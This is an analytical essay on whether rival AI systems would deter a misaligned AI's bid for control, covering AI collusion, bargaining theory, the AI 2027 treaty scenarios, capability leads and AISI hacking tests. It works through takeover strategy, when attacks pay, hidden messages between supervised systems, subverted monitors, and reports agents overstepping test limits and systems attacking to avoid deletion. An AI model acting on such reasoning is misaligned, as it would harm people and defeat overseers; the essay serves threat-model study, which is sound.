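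The models' willingness to contribute is encouraging, but it seems to be mostly habit. Several correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff at a given risk, yet hardly changed their contributions. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed their full share if there was any risk. GPT-5.6 Luna responded to the danger, contributing 7.7 units at a 10 percent risk and 20.1 at 90 percent. Qwen3-235B contributed only 10.1 units at 90 percent, about half its share. This version of the game may be a better match for a rival with its own goals than the version without a stated goal.

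Groups that mixed different models were fragile. GPT-5.6 Luna cut its contribution to 10.5 units when its five partners were copies of Grok 4.20, which usually overpaid. Qwen3-235B often paid its share for nine rounds and then paid nothing in the last. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups that had paid more than they needed to could still reach the target without the missing payment. A coalition with barely enough strength to deter a defector would have the same weakness, since one late withdrawal could make a bid for control worthwhile.

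Competition may also favour free-riders. In each of these groups, the player that contributes least earns the most, whether or not the group succeeds. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population in which agents tended to copy whichever model earned more. With only six agents, Qwen3-235B became the most common model. When the risk was 90 percent, these groups reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when models were picked at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best at moderate and high risk. If customers choose among a few leading AI systems and prefer those that do the least to protect everyone else, the result could be closer to that of the six-agent population.

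## Whether rivals would strike a bargain with the defector

A rival that free-rides gets nothing from the defector, so it might do better by trading its neutrality or help for a share of what the defector wins. Several AI systems could also agree to take control together and divide the world among themselves. Either arrangement would be collusion, in which AI systems secretly work together against the interests of the people they serve.

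Rival AI systems could gain from a bargain even if their goals differ. Two systems with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to trade, because one would lose whatever the other gained. But suppose two systems want to use the world's resources for different purposes, and people might switch both of them off. Each would rather have half a chance of getting everything than be switched off, so both would gain by overthrowing people and flipping a coin for the resources. By the same logic, either system could gain by siding with people against the other. Anyone who argues that AI systems would collude therefore has to explain why they would find it easier to deal with each other than with people.

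### The case for an alliance against people

Some people hope to play misaligned AI systems off against each other, since systems with no loyalty to each other should be willing to betray one another. For instance, the systems could supervise each other, with a reward for any that informs on the rest. A detailed reply from the online debate about AI risk describes several ways they might cooperate anyway, some much more exotic than others.

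The most exotic kind of bargain requires no communication. Suppose each system must choose between conspiring with the others and informing on them. If the choices are independent, each may do better by informing, whatever the others do. But better reasoners make fewer mistakes, so very capable systems might all make decisions in nearly the same way. A system that knew this could treat its own choice as evidence of what the others would choose. If it conspired and shared the gains honestly, so would they. If it planned to cheat them, they would be planning the same, and the conspiracy would fail. Each system would therefore conspire and keep its side of the deal. People could not take part, because they don't reason in the same way and can't predict systems that do.

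People can coordinate this way to a limited extent. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes a game in which each player silently picks a number above zero and everyone wins a prize if the numbers match. Most people pick 1. But nobody in that game gains by picking a different number, whereas a conspirator may gain a lot by informing on the others. The argument requires systems that reason almost identically and know that they do. Current models don't seem close to that, since some exploited their partners in the public-goods experiments.

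AI systems might also inspect each other's code. A system that had learned how to specify its own goals precisely could prove to the others what it wanted. Together they could then build a successor that pursued a weighted mix of their goals,

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ,

where *U*ᵢ measures how well an outcome serves system *i* and *w*ᵢ reflects that system's bargaining strength. They would hand all their resources to the successor, which would have no reason to favour any of them beyond the agreed weights. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar. People would be left out because, if they could specify their values and check an AI system against them, they would not have misaligned systems to begin with. One of the systems could teach them how, but it would then have another party to share with, and people could not tell a real lesson from a fake one.

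A successor that pursued a weighted mix of two systems' goals would not necessarily divide resources fairly. Suppose both systems value every unit of resources equally, a unit serves either goal equally well, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The successor would spend everything on the goal with the larger weight, because each unit counts for more there. If both systems valued resources by their square root, it would spend about 69 percent on that goal and 31 percent on the other. Systems that wanted as much as possible would need a lottery or a contract that fixed their shares. They would also need to prevent sabotage while they built the successor. Another problem is that a neural network's goals may not be expressible as a formula.

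Supervised systems might still exchange secret messages through slightly unusual phrasing or programming habits. Developers could reward one system for reporting these messages, but the first one it decoded might contain a persuasive argument for joining the conspiracy.

An alliance may not need any of these techniques. Oligarchs who fear and hate one another still exploit the same population, and rival colonial powers have cooperated to enslave local peoples. This may be because powerful parties can communicate faster and more fully with each other than with weaker ones. They have more chances to defend their interests, so the deals they reach tend to favour them.

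The reply illustrates this with a story about a pre-industrial tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations that hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to lead one nation's enemies into a trap in return for protection and a share of the wealth. That nation takes the offer seriously, but its diplomats meet the other nation's many times before they next meet the tribe, and they hint at the tribe's hostility to gain an advantage in a minor dispute. The other nation becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less useful, and eventually makes a better offer than the tribe could. The two nations then cooperate at the tribe's expense, although neither had set out to exclude it.

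This version is the most plausible because it needs no new technology, but it requires rivals that communicate with each other more than with people, and present AI systems mostly work for people. In some historical cases, the weaker party did find a partner. For example, Britain and France fought each other in North America for decades, and both had Native allies. Those allies lost much of their bargaining power once Britain won, so even a successful deal of this kind may protect the weaker party only while the rivalry lasts.

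### Whether a large conspiracy would hold together

Eric Drexler thinks developers can make collusion a losing strategy even for entirely selfish superintelligent systems. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) proposes dividing work among many specialised systems. Some would compete to propose plans and others to find faults in them, and people would choose among the plans. A deceptive plan would succeed only if every critic kept quiet about it.

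Drexler lists six conditions that affect whether collusion succeeds. The last column of the table shows how they apply to rival AI systems in the wider economy.

| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Rival systems in the wider economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | Few | Many | Many copies, but few model families |
| Effect of one refusal | The plan still works | The plan fails | Fatal to a secret plan, perhaps not to an open attack |
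| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Similar training data, uncertain goals |
| Communication | Any pair can talk freely | Only through narrow channels | Often possible over the internet |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to others | Made once, with little visible | Often repeated, partly visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Everyone knows the conditions above | Participants lack this knowledge | Capable systems could infer much of it |

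The threat of exposure could make honesty the safer choice. Suppose 20 systems could all deceive their developers, but the developers will retire every liar if even one system tells the truth. If each of the other 19 independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that they all do is 38 percent. A system that cares about staying in use then has a strong reason to tell the truth. But if the 19 always make the same choice, the chance that they all keep quiet is 95 percent, so Drexler's design depends heavily on real differences between the systems.

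Critics reply that 20 systems much smarter than people would see that they could all do better by working together, and would find a way to cooperate that the designers had missed. Drexler answers that people should want something close to a theorem before giving up a promising approach. The critics' claim covers every possible arrangement of AI systems, so one arrangement that prevented collusion would refute it.

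The critics accept that some sets of 20 systems would fail to cooperate, and that people might keep relatively weak systems from colluding. But they ask how those systems could protect anyone from stronger ones that another developer builds six months later. Drexler would use the weaker systems to design and test defences before the stronger ones arrived, while the defenders could still move first and control most of the resources.

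Drexler makes a good case that collusion isn't inevitable, at least inside a system that developers have carefully designed to prevent it. That case is less reassuring for competing AI systems that nobody has arranged to prevent collusion. One honest critic can expose a deceptive plan, but a defector that has already begun an open attack needs only enough partners and bystanders. In the five-system example, a bargain with the system that holds 20 percent of the power could be enough. Having more rivals can even help a conspirator find partners. Dictators often purge their inner circles because a plotter in a smaller circle has fewer people to recruit.

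### Whether AI systems would rather deal with people

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, ends in one version with misaligned AI systems taking over the world. Vitalik Buterin argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people would have better defences than the scenario allows. He reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to equip buildings with filters and sensors against biological weapons.

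The argument that rival systems would stop a defector assumes that the second-strongest system would help people. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objected that all the leading systems might be misaligned, because developers in a race would not accept the delay needed to align them. In the discussion that followed, Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and share the gains.

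Tom Davidson asked why AI systems would collude with each other rather than with some group of people. Only one system would have to change sides to expose the rest. People could make it an offer openly and back their promises with legal institutions they were committed to upholding. A conspirator's promises to other AI systems would be less credible because it would be planning to lie and break the law. Davidson compared this to revolutions, in which the winners often turn on each other after undermining the rule of law.

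Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that one misaligned system might help people defeat two others in return for 80 percent of all future resources. If the three systems seized control together and divided everything equally, it would get a third. On those figures, it should side with people if it thinks there is at least a 42 percent chance that they will win and keep their word, even if it is certain to get its third by conspiring.

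Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither enforce such a deal nor check whether the system meant to honour it. Ruthenis argued that the system would betray them once they stopped being useful, and could rig any tool it gave them for checking its intentions. Davidson addressed how legal institutions might help an AI system trust people, but a deal also requires people to trust the system.

Finnveden supported offering deals to AI systems but thought it less than 50 percent likely that people would credibly offer a large share of future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. Very capable systems might also accuse each other with arguments that people could not judge. And they might not need to trust each other's promises, because they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover.

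Davidson accepted that superintelligent systems might make useful deals that people failed to make, but argued that a few people could make an offer without all of humanity agreeing, and that a system that valued each further gain less than the last would not need a large share. Finnveden answered that a few individuals would struggle to give an AI system legal rights that others would never reverse, though a large sum in bitcoin might satisfy a system with modest wants.

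The disagreement therefore depends partly on the systems' goals. If a system wanted little, people could probably make it a better offer than a conspiracy could, but an ambitious system would want more, and people might refuse to give it. Davidson's point about legal institutions is also weaker today than it might be later, because AI systems cannot own property or sue over a broken contract. A promise to one of them depends on the good faith of whoever makes it. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would make such promises more credible.

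### What the defector's promise is worth

Fighting is wasteful, so both sides should prefer a settlement. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons rational states may still fight. They have private information about their strength and resolve, which they may misrepresent, and they may be unable to commit to a deal both would prefer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both problems, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence.

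Goldstein applies this theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* If side A wins with probability *p* and a fight destroys a share *d* of the prize, fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. These add up to 1 − *d*, so a peaceful settlement always has *d* more to divide. In the original version of the five-system example, a fight against four united rivals is worth 27 points to the defector and 63 to the rivals. Any peaceful division that gives the defector 27 to 37 points is at least as good for both sides as fighting, and the present division gives it 30.

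A settlement becomes impossible if both sides are too optimistic. Call A's own estimate of its chances *p*ᴬ and B's estimate of A's chances *p*ᴮ. A division that both prefer to fighting exists only if

*p*ᴬ − *p*ᴮ < *d* / (1 − *d*).

If a fight would destroy a tenth of the prize, a bargain is possible only when the defector's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds its rivals' estimate of that chance by no more than about 11 percentage points. For example, if the prize is worth 100 points, a fight would leave 90. A defector that thinks it has a 45 percent chance of winning would want at least 40.5 points to accept a bargain. If its rivals think it has only a 30 percent chance, they would want at least 63. Those demands add up to 103.5 points, so no division of the 100 would satisfy both sides.

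The defector may be unable to correct a rival's mistake about its strength. If it had found a way into its rivals' data centres, it could prove this only by revealing the weakness, which they would then fix. It would also have a reason to exaggerate its strength to a rival it wanted to recruit, so the rival should doubt its claims. Goldstein notes that nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war, and that there have been no wars between AI and people to learn from. There have been no wars between AI systems either.

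Even if everyone agrees about the odds, a rival still needs a reason to believe that the defector would hand over the promised share after winning. In the joint bid described earlier, the two smallest systems stood aside, and the wolf and the jackal had a two-in-three chance of winning 90 points, 36 of which would go to the jackal.

Suppose, though, that the wolf takes control of everything they capture. It comes out of the fight with 70 points of power, while the jackal still has its original 20. Keeping its promise would leave the wolf with 54 points. If it attacked the jackal instead, it would have a 70/90 chance of winning the 81 points left after a second fight, which is worth 63 points on average. The wolf would therefore give up at most 27 of the 90 points to avoid that fight. Joining the wolf would give the jackal a two-in-three chance of getting 27 points, which is worth 18, less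 than the 20 it has now, so it should refuse.

The jackal could solve this by capturing part of the winnings itself. If it controlled 36 of the 90 points after the first fight, attacking it would be worth only 54/90 × 81 = 48.6 points to the wolf, less than the 54 the wolf would have by keeping its word. This is one way to get the lasting bargaining power that Finnveden described. A rival considering a defector's offer would therefore need to know what it would itself control after the fight, regardless of what the defector promised.

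A promise to spare a rival is more credible than a promise to reward it, provided the rival keeps its strength. Suppose the system with 20 percent stays out of a lone bid, and the defector defeats the other three. The defector then has 70 points and the bystander has 20. Attacking the bystander would be worth only 63 points to the defector, so it would do better to leave the bystander alone. But then the original bid was a mistake, because a 37.5 percent chance of ending up with 70 points is worth about 26, less than the 30 the defector started with. The bid makes sense only if the defector expects to take the bystander's share later. A rival that wants to keep all it has can therefore treat the bid as evidence against the promise. This reasoning doesn't apply to a rival content with 5 points, since the bid could still be worthwhile if the defector left it that much.

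The defector might also use the captured computers to improve itself after its victory. It would have 3.5 times the bystander's power just after the first fight, and attacking the bystander would become worthwhile at about 6.4 times. Within months, the defector could gain more by breaking a promise to the bystander than by keeping it, even if it had made the promise sincerely.

Goldstein calls changes in relative strength power shifts. A side that expects its opponent to grow stronger may attack early, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. Rational sides may be able to adjust to gradual shifts by bargaining, but sudden shifts are more dangerous. New training or self-improvement could make an AI system much stronger very quickly, which gives rivals a reason to reject the defector's offer and fight while they still can.

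Some bargains themselves cause the power shift. In the dispute over the Golan Heights, holding the high ground would give either side a decisive military advantage, which made any agreement over the territory unstable. A defector would probably want something similar from a rival, such as access to its data centres or control of its security software. Once the rival had handed that over, it could no longer punish the defector for breaking its promise. The defector could deliver its side of the bargain first, but then the rival could keep what it had received and report the plot.

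### The treaty in AI 2027

People often solve commitment problems by relying on a court or government stronger than either party. AI systems that planned to overthrow the existing order could not use its courts, but they might build an enforcer of their own.

In one ending of AI 2027, the leading American and Chinese systems, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, are both misaligned and have somewhat different goals. In 2028 they agree to support each other against people. Each warns its own government about the other country's weapons, and both countries hand more of their military to AI. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace treaty under which a new system, Consensus-1, will replace them. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the goals of Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, but the governments believe it will want both countries to flourish. It later wipes out nearly all of humanity.

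The handover is designed so that neither AI system has to trust the other. Suppose the two sides are equally strong and one of them cheats when Consensus-1 has replaced 30 percent of each side's infrastructure. The cheater would control 70 percent of its own infrastructure, and the other 30 percent would join the opposing side. If the chance of winning is proportional to power, the cheater's would be 70/200, or 35 percent, compared with 50 percent before the handover began. Cheating would become less attractive with each further step. The parts already under Consensus-1 would also search for data centres that either side had hidden.

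All this assumes that the systems can give their successor exactly the goals they agreed on. *AI 2027* describes such treaties as impossible today but easy once someone has solved the alignment of superintelligent systems. In the story, Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies at 60 times human speed, solves this problem for itself, and uses the solution to build Agent-5. Each side must also find any flaw the other has hidden in the joint design. Even a slightly less capable system might miss one. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far more capable than any human genius, while DeepCent-2 was only mildly superhuman at the start of that year.

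The treaty also depends on only two parties mattering. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo said he imagined the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028, so that a deal between two systems could exclude everyone else. In a world with five strong systems, the other three would have to join the treaty, lose to the two that made it, or fail to notice it, and any of them might make a better offer to one side. The treaty also requires people to cooperate without understanding what they are agreeing to. By the time of the treaty in the story, both governments depend on AI advice, and Agent-5 has subverted the systems that were supposed to monitor it.

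*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a later scenario from a project with Kokotajlo's team, begins with three strong American companies and ends with a similar enforcer. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights so that it can ally with China's Deep-1. The two mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout the Chinese company, and neither can seize power without the other. Their mutual dependence enforces the bargain, but only while neither is strong enough to win alone.

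The two systems later bargain with Elara-3, an American system that is loyal to people. They estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over, but they threaten to use biological weapons. Elara-3 wants to avoid mass death and would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything, so it agrees to give them three quarters of space and keep the rest for the United States and its allies. An aligned rival might therefore concede more than its strength requires, because it cares about the people a fight would kill.

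The systems again design Consensus-1 to enforce their deal, but it takes nearly a year to make enough chips that can run nothing else. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and search for hidden data centres. They gradually bring data centres back online once auditors can check that servers aren't training AI and the first new chips arrive. The scenario's main writer considers it plausible that the deal would collapse and lead to world war. The writer took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after trying endings without it and running into problems, so the two stories don't provide independent support for such a treaty. They do show that a bargain between AI systems might have to last through a long period before its enforcer was ready, when either side could still cheat and people could still find out what the systems had agreed.

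## Whether rivals would notice in time and be strong enough

Four rivals that refuse every offer from the defector and agree to fight can still lose. The defector may be too far ahead of them, or may hide its preparations until it has nearly won. The rivals may take longer to react than the defector takes to finish, and attack may be easier than defence. An advantage on one of these points can make up for a weakness on another. Good defences could protect rivals with only half the defector's power, for example, but if nobody was watching, even rivals as powerful as the defector could lose within a day.

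### One winner or several

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of how likely it is that one AI system, rather than several, ends up shaping the future, if at least one seeks power. In their simplest version, a leading system prepares an attack that would permanently disable a second system, and the second system prepares a defence. The leader ends up alone if

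attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system's development trails the leader's. The time it takes a system to become capable of attacking or defending drops out, provided that it is the same for both.

Suppose the leader needs about 30 days to attack, and its rival is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to defend itself. The defence is ready on day 18, so both survive. Allowing for a few days' uncertainty, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance of a single winner at about 0.3 percent. If the attack takes 6 days and the rival is 60 days behind, a single winner is almost certain. They think it fairly likely that attacks will take less time than defences, and less time than the rival needs to catch up. Either would be enough for the leader to win.

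The second system is at a disadvantage in this version because it has no protection until it builds its own. Real rivals would start with whatever security their developers already had, and perhaps with copies stored elsewhere.

Several rivals are harder to defeat than one, because the leader has to beat each of them and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had an independent 80 percent chance against each of four rivals, it would have only a 41 percent chance of beating them all. But if all four relied on the same security software, the leader might be able to defeat them together by exploiting one flaw, and its chance could be close to 80 percent.

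A system that doesn't know whether it is the leader also has more reason to defend than to attack, since a stronger system might strike while the first was preparing its attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest keeping AI systems uncertain about one another's capabilities. This conflicts with Fearon's point that private information about strength can cause wars. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that information prevents wars by helping the parties reach a bargain, and they assume that AI systems can't bargain reliably. If AI systems can bargain reliably, secrecy might do more harm than good.

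Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for preferring several systems begins with a thought experiment in which each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If a single system wins, there is a 10 percent chance that it shares them. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would share them, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several systems would be safer, although a long war between them could kill people who had no part in it. The thought experiment also assumes that each system's values are independent of the others', which ignores the possibility of a shared flaw in training.

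### From a lead in time to a lead in power

If capability doubles every *T* months, a system that is *g* months ahead of a rival has

2^(*g*/*T*)

times the rival's capability. To match four equal rivals combined, it has to be four times as capable as each of them, which takes two doublings. That is a lead of 12 months if *T* is 6, or 6 months if *T* is 3.

The table below treats capability as power and sets *T* at 6 months. It gives the leader's chance of beating four equal rivals that fight together, first if chances are proportional to power, then to its cube.

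| Lead | Power compared with one rival | Chance against four (power) | Chance against four (cube of power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 26 percent | 4 percent |
| 6 months | 2 times | 33 percent | 11 percent |
| 12 months | 4 times | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 18 months | 8 times | 67 percent | 89 percent |

Small leads are enough to produce the shares in the five-system example. If the shares came entirely from differences in timing, the defector would be 1.6 months ahead of the system with 25 percent and 9.5 months ahead of the system with 10 percent.

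Most published estimates of the leading models' advantage compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose weights their developers keep private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the open-weight models' lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete in half of attempts. That length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means the best closed model could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If power were proportional to task length, four systems at the open-weight level would together have 2.3 times the leader's power.

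Other measurements from late 2026 are broadly similar. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in hacking, which matters more in a fight. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber capability and found that the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

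These figures also help show the gaps between laboratories, because Moonshot and Z.ai compete with the American leaders. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on one widely used index in September 2026, and open-weight models held the next four. Any company with a model in the top four was therefore closer to the leader on that index than Moonshot or Z.ai. All these gaps are well short of the 12-month lead a company would need to match four equal rivals if capability doubled every six months.

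That is reassuring only if the doubling time stays about the same. If AI research sped up until capability doubled every two months, a system with a four-month lead could match four rivals. Followers may also depend on the leader more than their scores show. If they keep up partly through distillation, as the American security agencies allege, a leader planning to seize control could stop selling access to its models and let the gap grow.

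Leads are also hard to measure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single fixed set of benchmarks gives a misleading history of the gap. Public scores omit models that companies still use only internally. A system's power depends on both how capable each copy is and how many copies it can run, so a slightly weaker model with three times the computing power might win.

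### When small advantages decide fights

The earlier calculations with five systems made chances of victory proportional to power or to its square. If they are proportional to its cube, the defector with 30 percent of the power beats a united 70 percent only 7 percent of the time:

0.30³ / (0.30³ + 0.70³) = 0.027 / 0.370 = 0.073.

If the fight destroys a tenth of the prize, the bid is worth about 0.07, far less than the 0.30 the defector already has. One rival's absence no longer makes the bid worthwhile. Even if the system with 25 percent stays out, the defector wins only 23 percent of the time and its bid is worth 0.21.

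Resisters with about 38 percent of all power are now enough to deter the defector, compared with 42 percent under the squared rule and 60 percent in the original version. The bid is worth making if the systems with 20 and 15 percent both stay out, which leaves 35 percent to resist, but not if the systems with 20 and 10 percent stay out, which leaves 40 percent.

The cubed rule helps the attacking side once it is larger than the resistance. If the two largest systems share a goal, their combined 55 percent of the power beats the other 45 percent about 65 percent of the time. Their bid is worth 0.58, more than the 0.55 they already hold, so they attack. Under the squared rule, the same bid was worth 0.54, and they would have held back. A single system that grew lawfully would also find a bid worthwhile at about 53 percent of the power, compared with 56.5 percent under the squared rule.

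If small advantages decide fights, free-riding by one rival matters less and shared goals matter more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the most extreme rule of this kind in their simplest version, where the side that finishes first is certain to win. They suggest that later work could replace this rule with probabilities based on the ratio or difference between the two sides' resources.

Hacking tests suggest that a modest improvement in a model can greatly increase what it can break into. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14 percent with Sol to 63 percent with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones,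 so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

### What AI systems can attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both Astra models broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

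AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

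The conditions favoured the attacker. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and that no person or AI system was responding to the attack, although automated protection software was running. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was small, had no real users or cloud services, and lacked the latest security updates. A rival AI company would probably have more to protect, but it would also have staff and AI systems watching for intruders.

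In a race between attack and defence, how long the attacks took matters more than the perfect score. Fifteen hours is far shorter than the three to seven months by which open-weight models trail the closed frontier. If an attack on a rival's data centres were as quick, the leader could attack long before the followers reached its present level, and they would have to rely on defences they already had. But breaking into one network is a small part of a bid for control. The defector would have to defeat every important rival, hold what it had captured, and keep people from switching it off.

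Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect several rivals to stretch an attacker's resources, so the price of an attack also matters. At $168 each, a thousand attacks like the one on AISI's network would cost $168,000. A large AI system might be able to afford attacks of this kind on every worthwhile target.

### What AI systems can defend

There is less evidence on defence, and most of it comes from officials' judgements rather than tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) cites Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He argues that attackers can give more of their work to AI because they can tell at once whether an attack has worked, while defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad update can cause the shutdown they were trying to prevent,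 so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

An AI system that defended only its own computers could avoid some of this delay, because it would suffer the consequences of its own mistakes and could judge the risk for itself. But it would need authority to change its own infrastructure without asking anyone, which would also help it try to seize control itself. Developers have good reason to withhold that authority from a system they don't fully trust.

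Defence can be more automatic when there is no emergency. The NCSC is building a programme called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents will find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe earlier cybersecurity work in which the balance between attacker and defender depends on how much each spends. If each finds one flaw in a system with many, they will probably find different ones, so the attacker gets in. If both search thoroughly, the defender may find and repair nearly all the flaws, leaving the attacker almost nothing to use. Rivals that did this work early would need much less time once a bid for control began.

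Ordinary precautions still seem to help. By September 2026, according to Martin, software makers had been issuing security updates at a record rate for several months, and no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks but said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This suggests that well-maintained systems can resist most present attackers. It is weaker evidence that they could resist a frontier AI system that defected, since both models in AISI's test did original security research.

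### How much warning rivals would need

The campaign described earlier, in which the defector fights its rivals one at a time from smallest to largest, shows how much the rivals would lose by noticing late. Suppose the rules are the same, except that the surviving rivals unite and attack the defector as soon as they notice what it is doing.

If the remaining rivals notice after the first rival has fallen, the defector has 36 points against their 60. On average it would end the campaign with about 21 points, less than the 30 it started with, so the threat of a response should deter it. If they notice only after the second rival has fallen, the defector has nearly 46 points against their 45 and would end with about 32 on average, so the threat should no longer deter it.

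If each victory took 15.4 hours, as in the median run of AISI's test, the second would come within 31 hours. The rivals would have about a day to detect the first attack, work out who was responsible, recognise it as part of a bid for control, and agree to respond. AI systems might manage this if they could contact one another and had permission to act, but their developers probably would not if a committee had to approve each step.

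AISI's experience gives some idea of how long an institution takes to respond. During a hacking test, some of its agents went well beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI, after reporting the incident in August, paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed its tests. It was ready to resume most of its work around the start of October. AISI could pause the tests much sooner than it could make them safe, and a quick pause might be enough to interrupt an attack. Repairs that took a month or more would come too late to stop an attempt to seize control that lasted two days, but they would help against the next attempt.

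A slower bid would give rivals more time but might be harder to recognise. A defector could spend three years buying companies, hiring lobbyists and winning government contracts without breaking the law until the last step. If capability doubled every six months, it would have to gain about 9.6 months of progress on all its rivals to go from 30 percent of the power to the 56.5 percent at which a bid is worth making under the squared rule. The rivals could see this happening, but they would also need a reason to treat a successful competitor as a threat.

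### Systems that cannot afford to wait

Some AI systems that seek control might reveal themselves by attacking too soon. One argument from the online debate about AI risk is that systems with incompatible goals threaten one another as well as people. It adds that a system can gather knowledge and resources by waiting, but other ambitious systems will appear in the meantime, and only one can win.

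In a simple version, the system's overall chance is its chance of overpowering people divided by the number of equally matched AI contenders. If the chance of overpowering people doubles each year and the number of contenders grows by half, waiting a year improves the overall chance by a third, so the system should wait until it is nearly certain to overpower people. If instead its chance of overpowering people grows by half while the number of contenders doubles, waiting a year lowers the overall chance by a quarter, so it should attack at once, even if its chance of success is only about one in a hundred. The systems that improve most slowly are therefore the most likely to attack early, and almost all of them would fail.

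New versions of the same product create this pressure too. If a developer changes a system's goals in an update, the old version may see its successor as a competitor that will soon have better training and more computing power. The old version would then have to act before the update or give up its goals.

The argument leaves out the value of carrying on peacefully, but the five-system example can include it. Suppose the defector cares only about the long run and expects newer systems to reduce its share from 30 percent to 15. Carrying on is now worth 0.15 to it. In the original version, a bid for control against four united rivals is worth 0.27, so the defector attacks even though it expects a 70 percent chance of losing. If the chances of winning are proportional to the cube of power, the bid is worth only 0.07, and the defector still does not attack.

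A system that expects its developer to delete it tomorrow has nothing to protect, so under either rule even a small chance of success would be enough for it to try to seize control, unless it feared punishment or disliked what the attempt required. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly conclude that if failing would leave an attacker no worse off than not attacking, it will attack whenever it thinks it has any chance of success.

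A failed bid for control would show everyone else that the danger was real and what an attack looked like. Developers might then fix the weaknesses it had used, as AISI did after its much smaller incident. Rivals that had expected others to deal with the problem might also be less willing to wait. If many systems were impatient, there could therefore be a series of failed attempts, each making the world harder to take over.

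This depends on the systems having ambitious goals that conflict. A system that only wanted one factory kept running would not need to hurry if its successors would leave the factory alone, nor would a system whose successor shared its goals and could pursue them in its place. Developers already replace their leading models every few months, so if present models had lasting ambitions that replacement would defeat, and thought they had little to lose by failing, some should already have tried to seize control. The incidents of 2026 don't clearly qualify as such attempts. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, but in most cases they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Exceeding the limits of a hacking test is also very different from seeking lasting power over everyone.

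Systems that tried early and failed would also be a biased sample of defectors. A system that expects to keep its lead has no reason to hurry, and it can study how others failed and how people responded. It might even provoke a weaker system into a hopeless attack so that frightened governments would restrict new competitors. Defences that had stopped ten early attempts would have been tested only against slow or desperate systems, and the eleventh system might be neither.
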